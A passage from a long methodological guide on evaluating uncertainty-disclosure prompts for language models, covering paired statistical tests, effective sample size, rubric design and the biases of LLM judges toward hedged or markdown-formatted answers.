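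The reference answers need checking too. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) audited 100 trivia questions graded by exact match and found right answers marked wrong, four for a DeepSeek model and three for Claude Sonnet 5. Correcting these and removing one disputed question raised measured accuracy from 86% to 90.9% for the DeepSeek model and from 88% to 91.9% for Claude. Grading errors of this size could easily exceed the effect of a prompt. They would also be more common for prompted answers if the grader failed to recognise an answer with a hedge or label attached.

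### Wording and forcefulness

How a user phrases a request can change how much a model hedges. *Demands Are All You Need* (2026), a student research project, put 100 questions to GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Half had factual answers, such as who wrote *Hamlet*, and half asked for opinions, such as whether remote work is better than office work. Each question appeared alone, with an invitation to "share any caveats or nuances", or with the demand "I need a straight answer. No maybes, no qualifiers, just tell me." A judge model scored the hedging in all 900 answers from 0 (none) to 4 (excessive):

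| Average hedging score | Caveats invited | Question alone | Straight answer demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Opinion questions | 2.38 | 1.59 | 0.43 |

The differences are large, but *Demands Are All You Need* can't separate the effect of forcefulness from that of content, because the forceful prompt also forbids qualifiers. Each model answered each version once, and nobody scored the answers for accuracy. A human rater gave the same score as the judge on 67 of 100 sampled answers and was within one point on 92. The factual questions were so easy that the models hardly hedged unless invited to, so the results don't show whether a forceful prompt removes justified hedges on hard ones.

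In a disclosure test, the prompts should match in tone as well as length. If the disclosure prompt is "You must flag every doubt" and the care-only prompt is "Please try to be careful", they also differ in forcefulness. The researcher can write a mild and a forceful version of every prompt and check whether the effect of disclosure appears with both.

Using several paraphrases of each prompt version guards against a result that depends on one particular wording. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) combined eight kinds of prompt with three levels of explicitness and wrote three variants of each combination, for a total of 72 prompts plus a baseline with no prompt.

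Xia and colleagues found that stated confidence is sensitive to rewording, but results elsewhere are mixed. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) tested small models that answer questions about images. In thick fog, one model was right 22% of the time, but its average stated confidence was 90%, 73% or 96% depending on the wording. The 96% came from the wording that told it to give a low number if the image was too unclear. *I-CALM* (2026) found that four paraphrases barely changed GPT-4o mini's calibration. In *Look It Up* (2025), two wordings produced confidence scores that correlated at 0.84 to 0.88 in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet. Scores can correlate highly even when one wording consistently produces higher ones, so the researcher should report results for each wording as well as the average.

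### Equal limits and one main outcome

All arms should have the same limits on answer length and reasoning, and the same temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026), which tests how models handle conflicting evidence, fixes the temperature and reasoning budget for each model across all conditions. The same reasoning setting doesn't guarantee the same amount of reasoning, so the amount of text the model actually produced is also worth recording.

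Equal limits can still favour the baseline, because a disclosure prompt uses up some of the space. Kassis also ran the long prompts on 60 bioinformatics problems, with a limit of 600,000 tokens or 35 minutes per attempt. Agents with the long prompt solved 46.7% and hit a limit in 88 of 180 attempts, while baseline agents solved 56.7% and hit a limit in 61. Among attempts in the first run that finished, the solve rates were almost identical, at 87.9% with the long prompt and 87.8% for the baseline. That comparison isn't conclusive, since the prompt affects which attempts finish. A disclosure test should set limits that answers rarely reach and report how often each arm reaches them.

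The researcher must also choose one main outcome and one main contrast before seeing the results. To decide whether to use a disclosure prompt, the researcher might compare accuracy in the "both" arm with the baseline. To test whether disclosure itself causes the gain, the researcher should compare "both" with "care only". The plan must also set the rubric and how to treat declined questions.

Five arms give ten pairwise comparisons, or 40 if each is made on four outcomes. If the prompts had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result with p below 0.05 would be 87%. The Holm correction reduces this risk by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) applied it to 40 comparisons of prompts. After one change of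 prompt, Claude Fable 5.1 rejected 18 of 20 flawed test items, up from 15. The p-value was 0.38 before correction and 1 after.

### Counting the answers that change

Suppose the baseline answers 300 of 500 questions correctly and the combined prompt 315, the three-point gain in the made-up example. Because both arms use the same questions, the researcher can see how each question's result changed:

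| | Prompted answer right | Prompted answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline answer right | 275 | 25 |
| Baseline answer wrong | 40 | 160 |

McNemar's test uses only the questions on which the two arms differ, called discordant pairs. If the prompt had no effect, each of the 65 discordant questions would be equally likely to change in either direction. With $b$ questions going from wrong to right and $c$ from right to wrong, the statistic is

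$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(40-25)^2}{65} \approx 3.46$$

which gives a p-value of about 0.06. In other words, a useless prompt would produce a split at least this uneven about 6% of the time.

*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses this form of the test. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a version with a continuity correction, which subtracts 1 from the difference between $b$ and $c$ before squaring. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses an exact version based on coin-toss probabilities. Both versions would give a p-value of about 0.08 here. The choice of version belongs in the plan because it can determine whether a borderline result is statistically significant.

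Treating the 300 and 315 right answers as coming from separate sets of questions would ignore the pairing and lose most of the information. The p-value would be about 0.33, because the calculation would have to allow for one set being easier.

A substantial benefit from the prompt remains possible despite the p-value of 0.06, because the 95% interval for the gain runs from −0.1 to 6.1 points. If the true gain were three points and the arms differed on 13% of questions, as here, the researcher would need roughly 1,100 questions for an 80% chance of detecting it. The test has very little power when there are few discordant pairs, meaning questions on which the arms differed. *Form, Not Content?* (2026), a placebo-controlled test of methods for helping small models repair code, had only six to eight such pairs in each main contrast. With so few, an exact test gives p below 0.05 only if every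 pair favors the same arm.

Running the baseline twice and comparing the results shows how many answers change through ordinary variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind and sets in advance the largest difference that counts as no change. If 30 questions change in each direction between two baseline runs, 60 in total, then most of the 65 changes under the prompt are probably noise.

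The comparison should count changes in correctness, not changes in text. Kim and Kang found that the answer text differed between their confidence prompt and their short-guess prompt on about 60% of questions, but their strict comparison also counted differences in spelling or detail.

### Why 2,500 answers may count as 500

Asking each question five times produces 2,500 answers per arm, but they are not independent. In the extreme case where the model gives the same answer all five times, the discordant counts are multiplied by five, to 200 and 125. McNemar's test then gives a p-value of about 0.00003, although the researcher has learned nothing new from the repeats.

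If every question has $m$ answers, $N$ answers carry about as much information as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, where $\rho$ is the correlation between results on the same question. With five answers and a correlation of 0.5, 2,500 answers count as about 833. The simplest remedy is to average the five results for each question in each arm, subtract one average from the other, and analyse the 500 differences. The same applies to paraphrased prompts.

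Treating related questions as independent also makes the standard error too small. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error 3.05 times as large, the same effect as having about one-ninth as many questions. On a set of mathematics problems translated into many languages, the ratio was 1.88. The researcher should therefore treat all the questions about a passage, or all the translations of a problem, as one unit, for instance by drawing whole groups at random when estimating the uncertainty.

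Collecting several answers per question still helps, because averaging them reduces the random variation in each question's score. Miller considers a case where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. With $K$ answers per question, the variance of average accuracy is $(1 + 2/K)/3$ times its value with one answer. Two answers reduce the variance by a third and four by half, but no number can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from which questions are in the set.

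Pairing cancels out much of the variation between questions, so averaging repeated answers to each question helps more. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two typical models that solve about half of the problems, a difference must reach about 11 points to be statistically significant without pairing or averaging. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

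Lowering the temperature to make answers more consistent is a poor substitute for averaging over repeated answers. Miller shows with a true/false example that it can turn random variation that averaging would remove into variation between questions, which remains after averaging. Lowering the temperature also changes the behaviour being tested.

### Labelling during or after answering

Researchers can use a disclosure prompt to request labels in the answer itself, or they can have the model label an answer it has already given. Labelling afterwards can't change the answer's accuracy, so it tests only whether the labels identify weak claims. Requesting labels in advance also tests whether having to label its claims changes what the model claims.

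A label placed before a claim may also affect the claim. When Kissling and colleagues inserted confidence phrases into their test sentences, accuracy usually fell. The largest drop was 15 points, for a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model with the phrase "I'm 25% confident". This shows that such text can change which answer a model chooses, but a model's own labels might not do the same harm, because the researchers inserted the phrase regardless of what the model knew.

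The meaning of a confidence figure also depends on when the model gives it. A figure given before any reasoning estimates the chance that the model will solve the question, while a later one estimates the chance that a particular answer is right (*CALIBER*, 2026). Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked for both. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics, the later figure had a lower ECE (0.21 against 0.29) and a higher AUROC (0.77 against 0.61). Most other gains from the later figure were modest, and on logic questions these two models' earlier figures were better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

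The quality of citations may also depend on when they are added. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared methods that cite sources while writing with methods that add citations to a draft. Human raters found every claim properly supported in 78% of answers with citations added to a draft and 69% of answers with citations added during writing. But the two groups included different methods and, in one case, a different underlying model, so timing may not explain the whole gap.

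In the five-arm design, the researcher can also use a follow-up request to ask for a confidence figure after every answer, which gives the baseline answers a stated confidence without altering them. Each request must present the answer in the same way, because *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer attributed to the user. Prompted answers may already contain a figure that the model can copy, so the researcher should remove it before asking.

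## Scoring both sets of answers with a rubric

To score the answers from every arm with a rubric, the researcher defines levels for each criterion, gives each criterion a weight, and decides who grades, which reference answers the graders see and how to settle disagreements. For the Noda question, an answer might score 2 points on the criterion "correct" for an age of 20, 1 for a range that contains 20, and 0 for anything else.

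Many large rubrics replace levels with a long list of yes-or-no criteria. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 legal and financial professionals wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria. Each criterion must test a single point, contain everything the grader needs to know, and not overlap with another, so that a model doesn't lose points twice for one mistake. The writer first rates the criterion's importance on six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then picks a weight from −10 to 10, excluding 0. Negative weights are for faults, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code.

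A common way to score an answer is to divide its points by the most it could earn:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_k w_k m_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $m_k$ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't.

### How current rubrics treat uncertainty

*InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) includes part of a rubric for a medical question about hedging. A user asks for a definitive statement about saffron tea as a treatment for mild depression. The rubric has 15 criteria, including these three:

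| Criterion | Points | Original model | After training with rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the tea works as well as other antidepressants | −10 | Met | Not met |
| Explains that it may help mood but isn't a sufficient treatment alone | +8 | Not met | Met |
| Discusses trial evidence while preserving uncertainty about the effect | +7 | Not met | Met |

On these three criteria, the original model scores −10/15, or −0.67, and the trained model scores 1. A stock phrase such as "I may be wrong" would earn no points, because the points depend on what the answer says about the tea. But the last criterion breaks the single-point rule in *PRBench*, because an answer can fail it either by discussing the trials without caution or by being cautious but ignoring the trials.

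HealthBench, OpenAI's set of medical conversations, sorts its cases into seven themes. One theme, responding under uncertainty, tests whether a model expresses uncertainty when the situation is ambiguous or the medical evidence is weak (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). *PRBench* instead sorts individual criteria into categories, one of which is "Handling Uncertainty". A category score is more useful than a theme score for testing a disclosure prompt, because a case about uncertainty can also include criteria on other matters.

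HealthBench also has labels for the kind of uncertainty a prompt involves. Physicians agreed on whether each of 711 prompts involved reducible uncertainty, only irreducible uncertainty, or none (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*). Reducible uncertainty comes from missing context or ambiguous phrasing, while irreducible uncertainty is genuine medical ambiguity. *ClinAlign* (2026) draws similar distinctions but treats uncertainty as irreducible if resolving it requires an in-person examination or test.

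These labels let a rubric reward different responses in different cases. If an important detail is missing, the model should ask for it, and a general warning shouldn't earn full marks. If the evidence is weak, the model should explain that. If the question contains everything needed for a settled answer, hedging should earn no points.

### A total that rises while correctness falls

Suppose graders use a simpler rubric, with five criteria worth 0 to 2 points each, and give the two sets of answers these average scores (the numbers are made up):

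| Criterion | Baseline | Prompted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.6 | 1.5 | −0.1 |
| Complete | 1.5 | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| States uncertainty | 0.2 | 1.6 | +1.4 |
| Labels evidence | 0.1 | 1.7 | +1.6 |
| Clear | 1.7 | 1.5 | −0.2 |
| Total | 5.1 | 7.7 | +2.6 |

The total score rises by about half, although the prompted answers are less correct, less complete and less clear. The test is circular because the rubric gives points for including uncertainty and labels, which the model was prompted to include. A model could gain 3 points by adding the same hedge and label to every answer.

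*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) found a milder version of this problem in a real rubric. Three Korean language and literature students scored 30 essays on a 100-point scale. They had helped write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier set came from language models. The models' essays averaged 71.79 and the school students' essays 53.44. Two formal criteria, spelling and appropriate register, accounted for 44.7% of the gap. The school students had the highest average for creative content, 4.44 points compared with 0.56 to 2.78 for the four models. Only six essays came from school students, so the study is weak evidence about students in general, but it illustrates how a total score can hide an opposite result on one criterion.

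The total can also look more reliable than its parts. Park and Han used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) to measure agreement among three readers. The ICC is 1 when differences between the answers account for all the variation in scores and near 0 when the scores mostly reflect who graded them. The ICC for the readers' average scores was 0.82 for the total, 0.41 for creative content and 0.23 for natural Korean phrasing.

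### Crediting a hedge only where doubt is warranted

Reporting each criterion separately would show the drop in correctness, but the "states uncertainty" criterion would still reward misplaced hedges, so the researcher needs a rule for when doubt is warranted. For a medical question with weak evidence, experts can decide whether it is warranted before anyone sees the answers. Ken Noda's age isn't in dispute, so any doubt about it concerns the model's knowledge, and a hedge is useful if the answer is wrong.

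For factual questions, one solution is to average two percentages: the share of wrong answers that contain a hedge and the share of right answers that don't. Suppose that each made-up score above comes from 100 answers, all scored either 0 or 2. The baseline then has 80 right answers and 10 hedged ones, and the prompted set has 75 right and 80 hedged. If hedges are equally common on right and wrong answers, the result is:

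| | Baseline | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers with a hedge | 2 of 20 (10%) | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Right answers without a hedge | 72 of 80 (90%) | 15 of 75 (20%) |
| Average of the two percentages | 50% | 50% |

Both sets earn 1 point out of 2, so the gain of 1.4 disappears. If the prompted model had hedged the same 20 wrong answers but only 15 of the right ones, both of its percentages would be 80% and it would earn 1.6. Because wrong answers are in the minority, a baseline that never hedged would score 80% without the averaging of percentages, just by being right 80% of the time.

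The rubric can give an answer 2 points for an accurate evidence label, −2 for a wrong one, and 0 for no label. If 85 of the 100 prompted answers have a label and 50 of those labels are accurate, the average label score is (100 − 70)/100 = 0.3. If the baseline has five labels, all accurate, its average is 0.1. With both changes, the baseline totals 5.9 and the prompted answers total 5.7, which reverses the original result.

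Even after the researcher corrects the rubric, the total depends on the weights. Doubling the weight of the label criterion would make the two totals equal without changing any answer. The researcher should therefore report each criterion separately and judge the prompt mainly by the outcome they chose in advance.

### Grading against a reference answer

Without a reference answer, a judge model has to work out for itself whether an answer is correct. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) first measured how much each judge model knew about the task it was grading, then varied whether the judge's prompt contained the reference answer and where it appeared. Across three languages, judges without a reference tended to give credit to wrong answers. In the most extreme case, adding reference information reversed 85% of the verdicts. The changes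 generally agreed with a sample of human annotations.

Strong models need references too, as *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) found with questions about perovskite solar cells:

| Claude Opus 5.5 as judge | With reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the true verdict | 99.4% | 84.9% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.982 | 0.557 |
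| Wrong answers accepted | 0.1% | 11.1% |
| Right answers rejected | 2.3% | 30.7% |
| Accuracy that the judge would report | 20.1% | 23.0% |

The reported accuracies differ by only about three percentage points because the two kinds of error the judge makes without a reference largely cancel out. A plausible overall accuracy therefore doesn't show that the individual verdicts are correct. Both kinds of error would distort a measure that depends on which answers are wrong, such as the hedge score above.

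A reference can matter more than detailed criteria. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had six model configurations answer questions from Taiwanese national examinations and grade one another's answers. For twelve of the questions, Lin removed parts of the grading material:

| What the judges saw | Agreement between judges (ICC) |
|---|---|
| Official answer, criteria and levels | 0.880 |
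| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the official answer as well as the criteria raised scores by 7.4% of full marks. Judges could still tell good answers from bad on a mathematics question, presumably because they could solve it themselves. No human marked the answers, so the experiment measures consistency, not validity. Three of the twelve questions also had no official answer to remove. This evidence doesn't justify dropping the criteria from a disclosure test, because a judge can't use a reference answer of "20" to decide where a hedge belongs or whether a label is accurate.

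A reference answer helps a judge less when many answers are acceptable. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested small models built to give quick verdicts. With a reference answer, one of them was 88% accurate on questions with checkable answers. On a set that tested whether answers followed precise instructions, the same model was 28% accurate with a reference and 50% with a checklist. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that a reference helps when it is the only acceptable answer and does harm when it is one of many. Correctness on factual questions often has one acceptable answer, while completeness and clarity usually don't. A researcher could therefore have a judge score correctness against the reference, then score the other criteria in a separate request without it.

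The judge might not follow the reference it is given. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones, and scores became unreliable when the reference conflicted with what the judge had learned in training. A correct reference could also lead to unreliable scores if the judge has learned something false or out of date.

### Wrong answers that judges accept

Some judges accept most answers, including incorrect ones. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, AICET, an educational technology centre at the National University of Singapore, had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had all 14 judge it. The judges recognised over 96% of the correct feedback but less than 25% of the incorrect. Their overall accuracy looked good because most of the feedback was correct.

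Errors like these shrink the difference between two sets of answers. Let $s$ be the share of right answers that a judge accepts and $r$ the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If the true accuracy is $a$, the judge will report

$$\hat{a} = s\,a + (1-r)(1-a)$$

With $s = 0.96$ and $r = 0.25$, a baseline with 80% accuracy appears to have 91.8%, and prompted answers with 75% accuracy appear to have 90.8%. A drop of five points looks like a drop of one. Solving for $a$ gives a correction:

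$$a = \frac{\hat{a} + r - 1}{s + r - 1}$$

To estimate $s$ and $r$, the researcher needs people to grade a sample that contains many wrong answers. The researcher needs separate estimates for baseline and prompted answers because hedges or labels may affect the judge's verdicts. The correction also makes random error nearly five times as large, since the denominator here is only 0.21.

The AICET figures don't describe every judge. Without a reference, Claude Opus 5.5 caught about 89% of the wrong answers about solar cells but rejected many right ones. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) found a judge that was too strict about answers to legal questions:

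| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge agreed with human graders on 88.3% of answers, but it put accuracy at 62.1% and they put it at 72.0%. It sometimes rejected answers that were consistent with the facts but lacked detail. If a disclosure prompt makes answers less specific, a judge like this could report a drop in accuracy that human graders wouldn't find. The researcher should therefore report how often the judge wrongly rejects answers and how often it wrongly accepts them, because an agreement percentage combines the two.

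### How far human graders agree

As with risk-of-bias ratings, a judge model's kappa means little without the kappa between human experts. Akyürek and colleagues compared three judge models with two experts on 101 tasks. The average kappa between judge and experts was 0.605 for GPT-4.1, 0.603 for o4-mini and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 0.589 between the two experts. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini thus agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, but none of the three models came close to perfect agreement.

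HealthBench's physicians made 60,896 yes-or-no judgements on 29,511 cases, each with a conversation, an answer and a criterion. They disagreed in 22.5% of cases. GPT-4.1, the judge model, had a macro F1 (the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met") of 0.709. The physicians' scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across the themes.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in how strictly physicians graded explained little of this disagreement. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where important information was missing or ambiguous, 13.4% of those with only genuine medical ambiguity, and 13.2% of those with no uncertainty. Hedging cases had the lowest disagreement rate of any group, at 19.2%. These results suggest that graders can often agree about an answer to an uncertain question if the question is complete. But the uncertainty categories explained only about 3% of the variation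 in disagreement, so clearer questions would not remove most of it.

Bavaresco (2025) compared judge models with human judgements on over 70,000 items and found that agreement varied from task to task and even within tasks. A judge that works for medical advice therefore needs another check before it grades trivia. That check can include control answers prepared in advance. In Lin's experiment, a blank answer sheet scored zero in all 432 gradings, and a sheet of official answers averaged 99% of full marks. *GPBam* (2026), a German law benchmark, also submits the official solution to a different case as a control. A disclosure test could add a wrong answer with careful hedges and evidence labels, and a right answer with neither. If the wrong answer scores higher on correctness, the judge is responding to the disclosure.

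### Reordering and relabelling the levels

The layout of a rubric can affect its scores. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested five judge models with a scale from 1 to 5. They listed the levels in descending or random order, or replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. The table gives the rank correlation between the judge's scores and a set of comparison scores:

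| Judge and dataset | Original | Descending | Random | Letters | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, BiGGen Bench | 0.569 | 0.585 | 0.596 | 0.564 | 0.575 |
| Qwen3-8B, BiGGen Bench | 0.509 | 0.524 | 0.487 | 0.485 | 0.480 |
| Qwen3-8B, Vicuna Bench | 0.664 | 0.550 | 0.514 | 0.581 | 0.611 |

The changes were small for GPT-4o and sometimes helped. They were much larger for the smaller Qwen3-8B on Vicuna Bench, which has only 320 answers and uses GPT-4.1's scores as the reference instead of human ones. A correlation also wouldn't change if a layout raised every score by the same amount. Grading both sets of answers with the same layout prevents such a shift from favouring either set, and repeating the grading with a second layout shows whether the result depends on the layout.

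Scores given without a reference answer are unstable even when the layout stays the same. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models and found that their ratings changed between runs and clustered near the top of the scale, which makes two sets of answers harder to tell apart.

### When graders disagree

When two human graders disagree, there is no majority to settle the score, and about 94% of HealthBench's graded cases had only two graders. The researcher can average the two scores or bring in a third grader, but should choose the rule before grading begins. *GPBam* uses three judge models from different developers and takes the median of their scores, which limits the effect of one unusually strict or lenient judge.

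Taking the median of several judges' scores doesn't help when the judges make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 grading errors that one fast judge made on HealthBench. Three language models repeated its wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. Across the datasets, the median of the three never beat the most accurate single judge and fell as much as 12.8 points below it. This comparison favours the single judge because the researchers picked it using the same answers, when normally nobody knows in advance which judge will be best.

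To suit judges that are too lenient, AICET treated feedback as wrong if at least four of the 14 judges rejected it. This rule cut the largest error in the models' estimated quality from 17.6% to 2.8%, while a majority vote cut it only to 14.8%. With strict judges like the one in *Beyond Case Law*, the same rule would increase the error, because a few mistaken rejections would be enough to fail a right answer. Human grades can show whether judges are too lenient or too strict. When AICET used human grades for five models' feedback to estimate each judge's error rates, the largest error fell to 1.2%, but the annotation took about 200 hours.

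## How wording, length and format distort the grades

When a judge model makes the same mistakes on baseline and prompted answers, the difference between their scores shrinks. If it makes more mistakes on one set, it can produce a difference where none exists. A disclosure prompt makes such a false difference more likely because it adds hedges and labels to the answers, often makes them longer, and may add formatting.

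### Hedges added to unchanged answers

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, an early dataset for testing how hedges affect grades. Its main part contains 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's New Bing gave to factual questions. People had already marked each answer right or wrong. The researchers made two more versions of every answer, one with a hedge such as "I'm not sure" and one with a phrase such as "I am confident". Five judge models graded all three versions against a reference answer. All three made the same claim, so they should have received the same verdict.

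The table shows how often each judge gave the correct verdict on GPT-4's answers:

| Judge | Right answers, original | Right answers, hedged | Wrong answers, original | Wrong answers, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 46.8% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 67.9% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 85.3% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 91.7% | 88.5% |
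| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 82.1% | 88.6% |

A hedge made four of the five judges more likely to reject an answer, so they graded right answers less accurately and wrong ones more accurately. GPT-4 Turbo became slightly less likely to reject hedged answers. GPT-4o's accuracy on right answers fell 19 points while Llama 3 70B's fell only three, although the researchers concluded that larger models were more robust. On New Bing's right answers, GPT-4o's accuracy fell much less, from 88.9% to 82.3%. Phrases that expressed certainty had less effect than hedges.

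Hedging barely changed human graders' accuracy. Nine people graded 100 of the items, three for each version, and they were correct 87.3% of the time on the original answers and 87.0% on the hedged ones. The sample mixed right and wrong answers, so opposite effects could partly have cancelled out. But GPT-4o's accuracy still falls from about 90% to 80% on all 2,000 answers, with right and wrong ones mixed in the same way. The human graders agreed with one another less about hedged answers, with an average kappa of 0.68 instead of 0.79. They also had an answer key, and ordinary readers, who don't, may react differently.

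A penalty this large could invalidate a test of a disclosure prompt. Suppose baseline and prompted answers are both 60% accurate, and every prompted answer contains a hedge. At GPT-4o's error rates from the table, the judge's grades would give an accuracy of 62.8% for the baseline and 48.8% for the prompted answers. The prompt would seem to lower accuracy by 14 points when it had only changed the wording.

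### A penalty that disappeared

Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, tried to extend this finding to other languages and ended up revising it. They put 320 short factual questions into English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Each question had a right and a wrong answer, and each answer had a firm version and a version with a mild hedge such as "I think" or "probably". The resulting dataset, PolyJudge-Uncertain, has 5,120 answers. GPT-4o mini judged them with access to a reference answer.

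In their pilot, which had 80 answers to five questions, the judge accepted 95% of the firmly worded right answers but only 60% of the hedged ones. The researchers read the errors and found that some of the Hindi templates were unnatural or ambiguous, so the judge could have misread them. After they simplified the templates and added questions, the judge accepted 99.84% of the firm right answers and 99.92% of the hedged ones. It made only ten errors in 5,120 verdicts, and seven of them came from a question whose answer key counted "Luna" as a wrong name for the Moon.

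The researchers also asked the judge to choose the more correct of two answers or declare a tie. Here the wording still mattered:

| Pair | Judge chose firm answer | Judge chose hedged answer | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged answer right, firm answer wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

The two studies' results on single answers can both be true because the studies used hedges of different strengths. EMBER used hedges in proportion to how often language models write them, and many of these are strong. About 10% are "I cannot provide a definitive answer", 7% are "seems unlikely" and 4% are "I don't know". A judge might reasonably treat "I don't know" as a refusal to answer, and "seems unlikely" can turn a claim into its denial, whereas "I think" does neither.

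The two studies also used different kinds of answers. EMBER's come from real chatbots and often contain extra detail, so some are hard to grade even without a hedge. GPT-4o rejected about 7% of GPT-4's right answers in their original form. In the later study, each answer was a single sentence built around either the reference answer or a clearly different one, so there were few borderline cases in which a hedge could change the verdict. The judges were also different models, and EMBER's results show how much judges vary. A disclosure test uses real answers, so a researcher can't assume that judges won't penalize hedges.

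In paired comparison, the judge may have to choose between two correct answers that differ only in wording. This problem doesn't arise when it grades a single answer, because it only has to compare that answer with the reference. The judge could have declared a tie between two correct answers, as it usually did when both answers were wrong.

Preferring the firm answer when both are right isn't clearly a mistake, since OpenAI's ranking of outcomes also puts a confident right answer above a hedged right one. But that ranking puts a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one, and when both answers were wrong, the judge preferred the confident one in most of the cases where it didn't declare a tie. Datta and Baitalik add that firm wording may look more like the short answers that such questions call for. They used one judge and one prompt, and no human graders.

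In EMBER, model judges sometimes preferred a wrong response because the right one contained hedges. A second part of the dataset pairs a right response to an instruction with a wrong one. GPT-4o chose the right response 93.3% of the time when neither had a hedge, 88.3% when only the right one did, and 96.2% when only the wrong one did. The researchers also had Llama 3 70B compare GPT-4o's responses with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model. GPT-4o won 58.6% of these comparisons, but 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to its responses.

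Paired grading is therefore a poor way to compare the accuracy of baseline and prompted answers. In the earlier made-up example with 500 questions, both answers were right on 275, only the baseline on 25, and only the prompted answer on 40. If every prompted answer had a hedge and the judge chose the unhedged answer whenever both were right, it would choose the baseline 300 times and the prompted answer 40 times, even though the prompted answers were right on 15 more questions.

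### Markdown and informal English

Disclosure prompts can also change an answer's layout. A model may put its stated confidence in bold, list uncertainties as bullet points, or add a heading for sources. Chatbots usually produce this formatting with markdown, a set of symbols that software turns into headings, bold text and lists.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judge models on 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain prose. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The bias score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, so 0 means no preference and 1 means the judge always chose markdown. The scores were 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o.

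Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so part of this preference may be justified. To check, Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs themselves. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time and GPT-4o chose it 53%. The human figure is based on only 60 verdicts, so its margin of error is about 13 points either way. The smallest gap between the people and those four judges, 17 points, could be mostly noise, but the largest, 40 points, could not. The two people gave the same verdict on only 53% of the pairs, which suggests that the choice made little difference to them.

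The preference for markdown also depended on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose markdown in every comparison of mathematical answers, but for creative writing their scores were 0.25 and 0, respectively. A disclosure test with mostly technical questions is therefore more exposed to this bias.

Telling a judge to ignore style may not be enough. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing, then rewrote each with grammatical errors, in informal language, and with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. They intended the content to stay the same. One informal solution reads in part "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides". Two judge models scored the answers from 1 to 10, with explicit instructions not to penalize grammar, style or informal language. The table shows how many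 points the essays lost on average:

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
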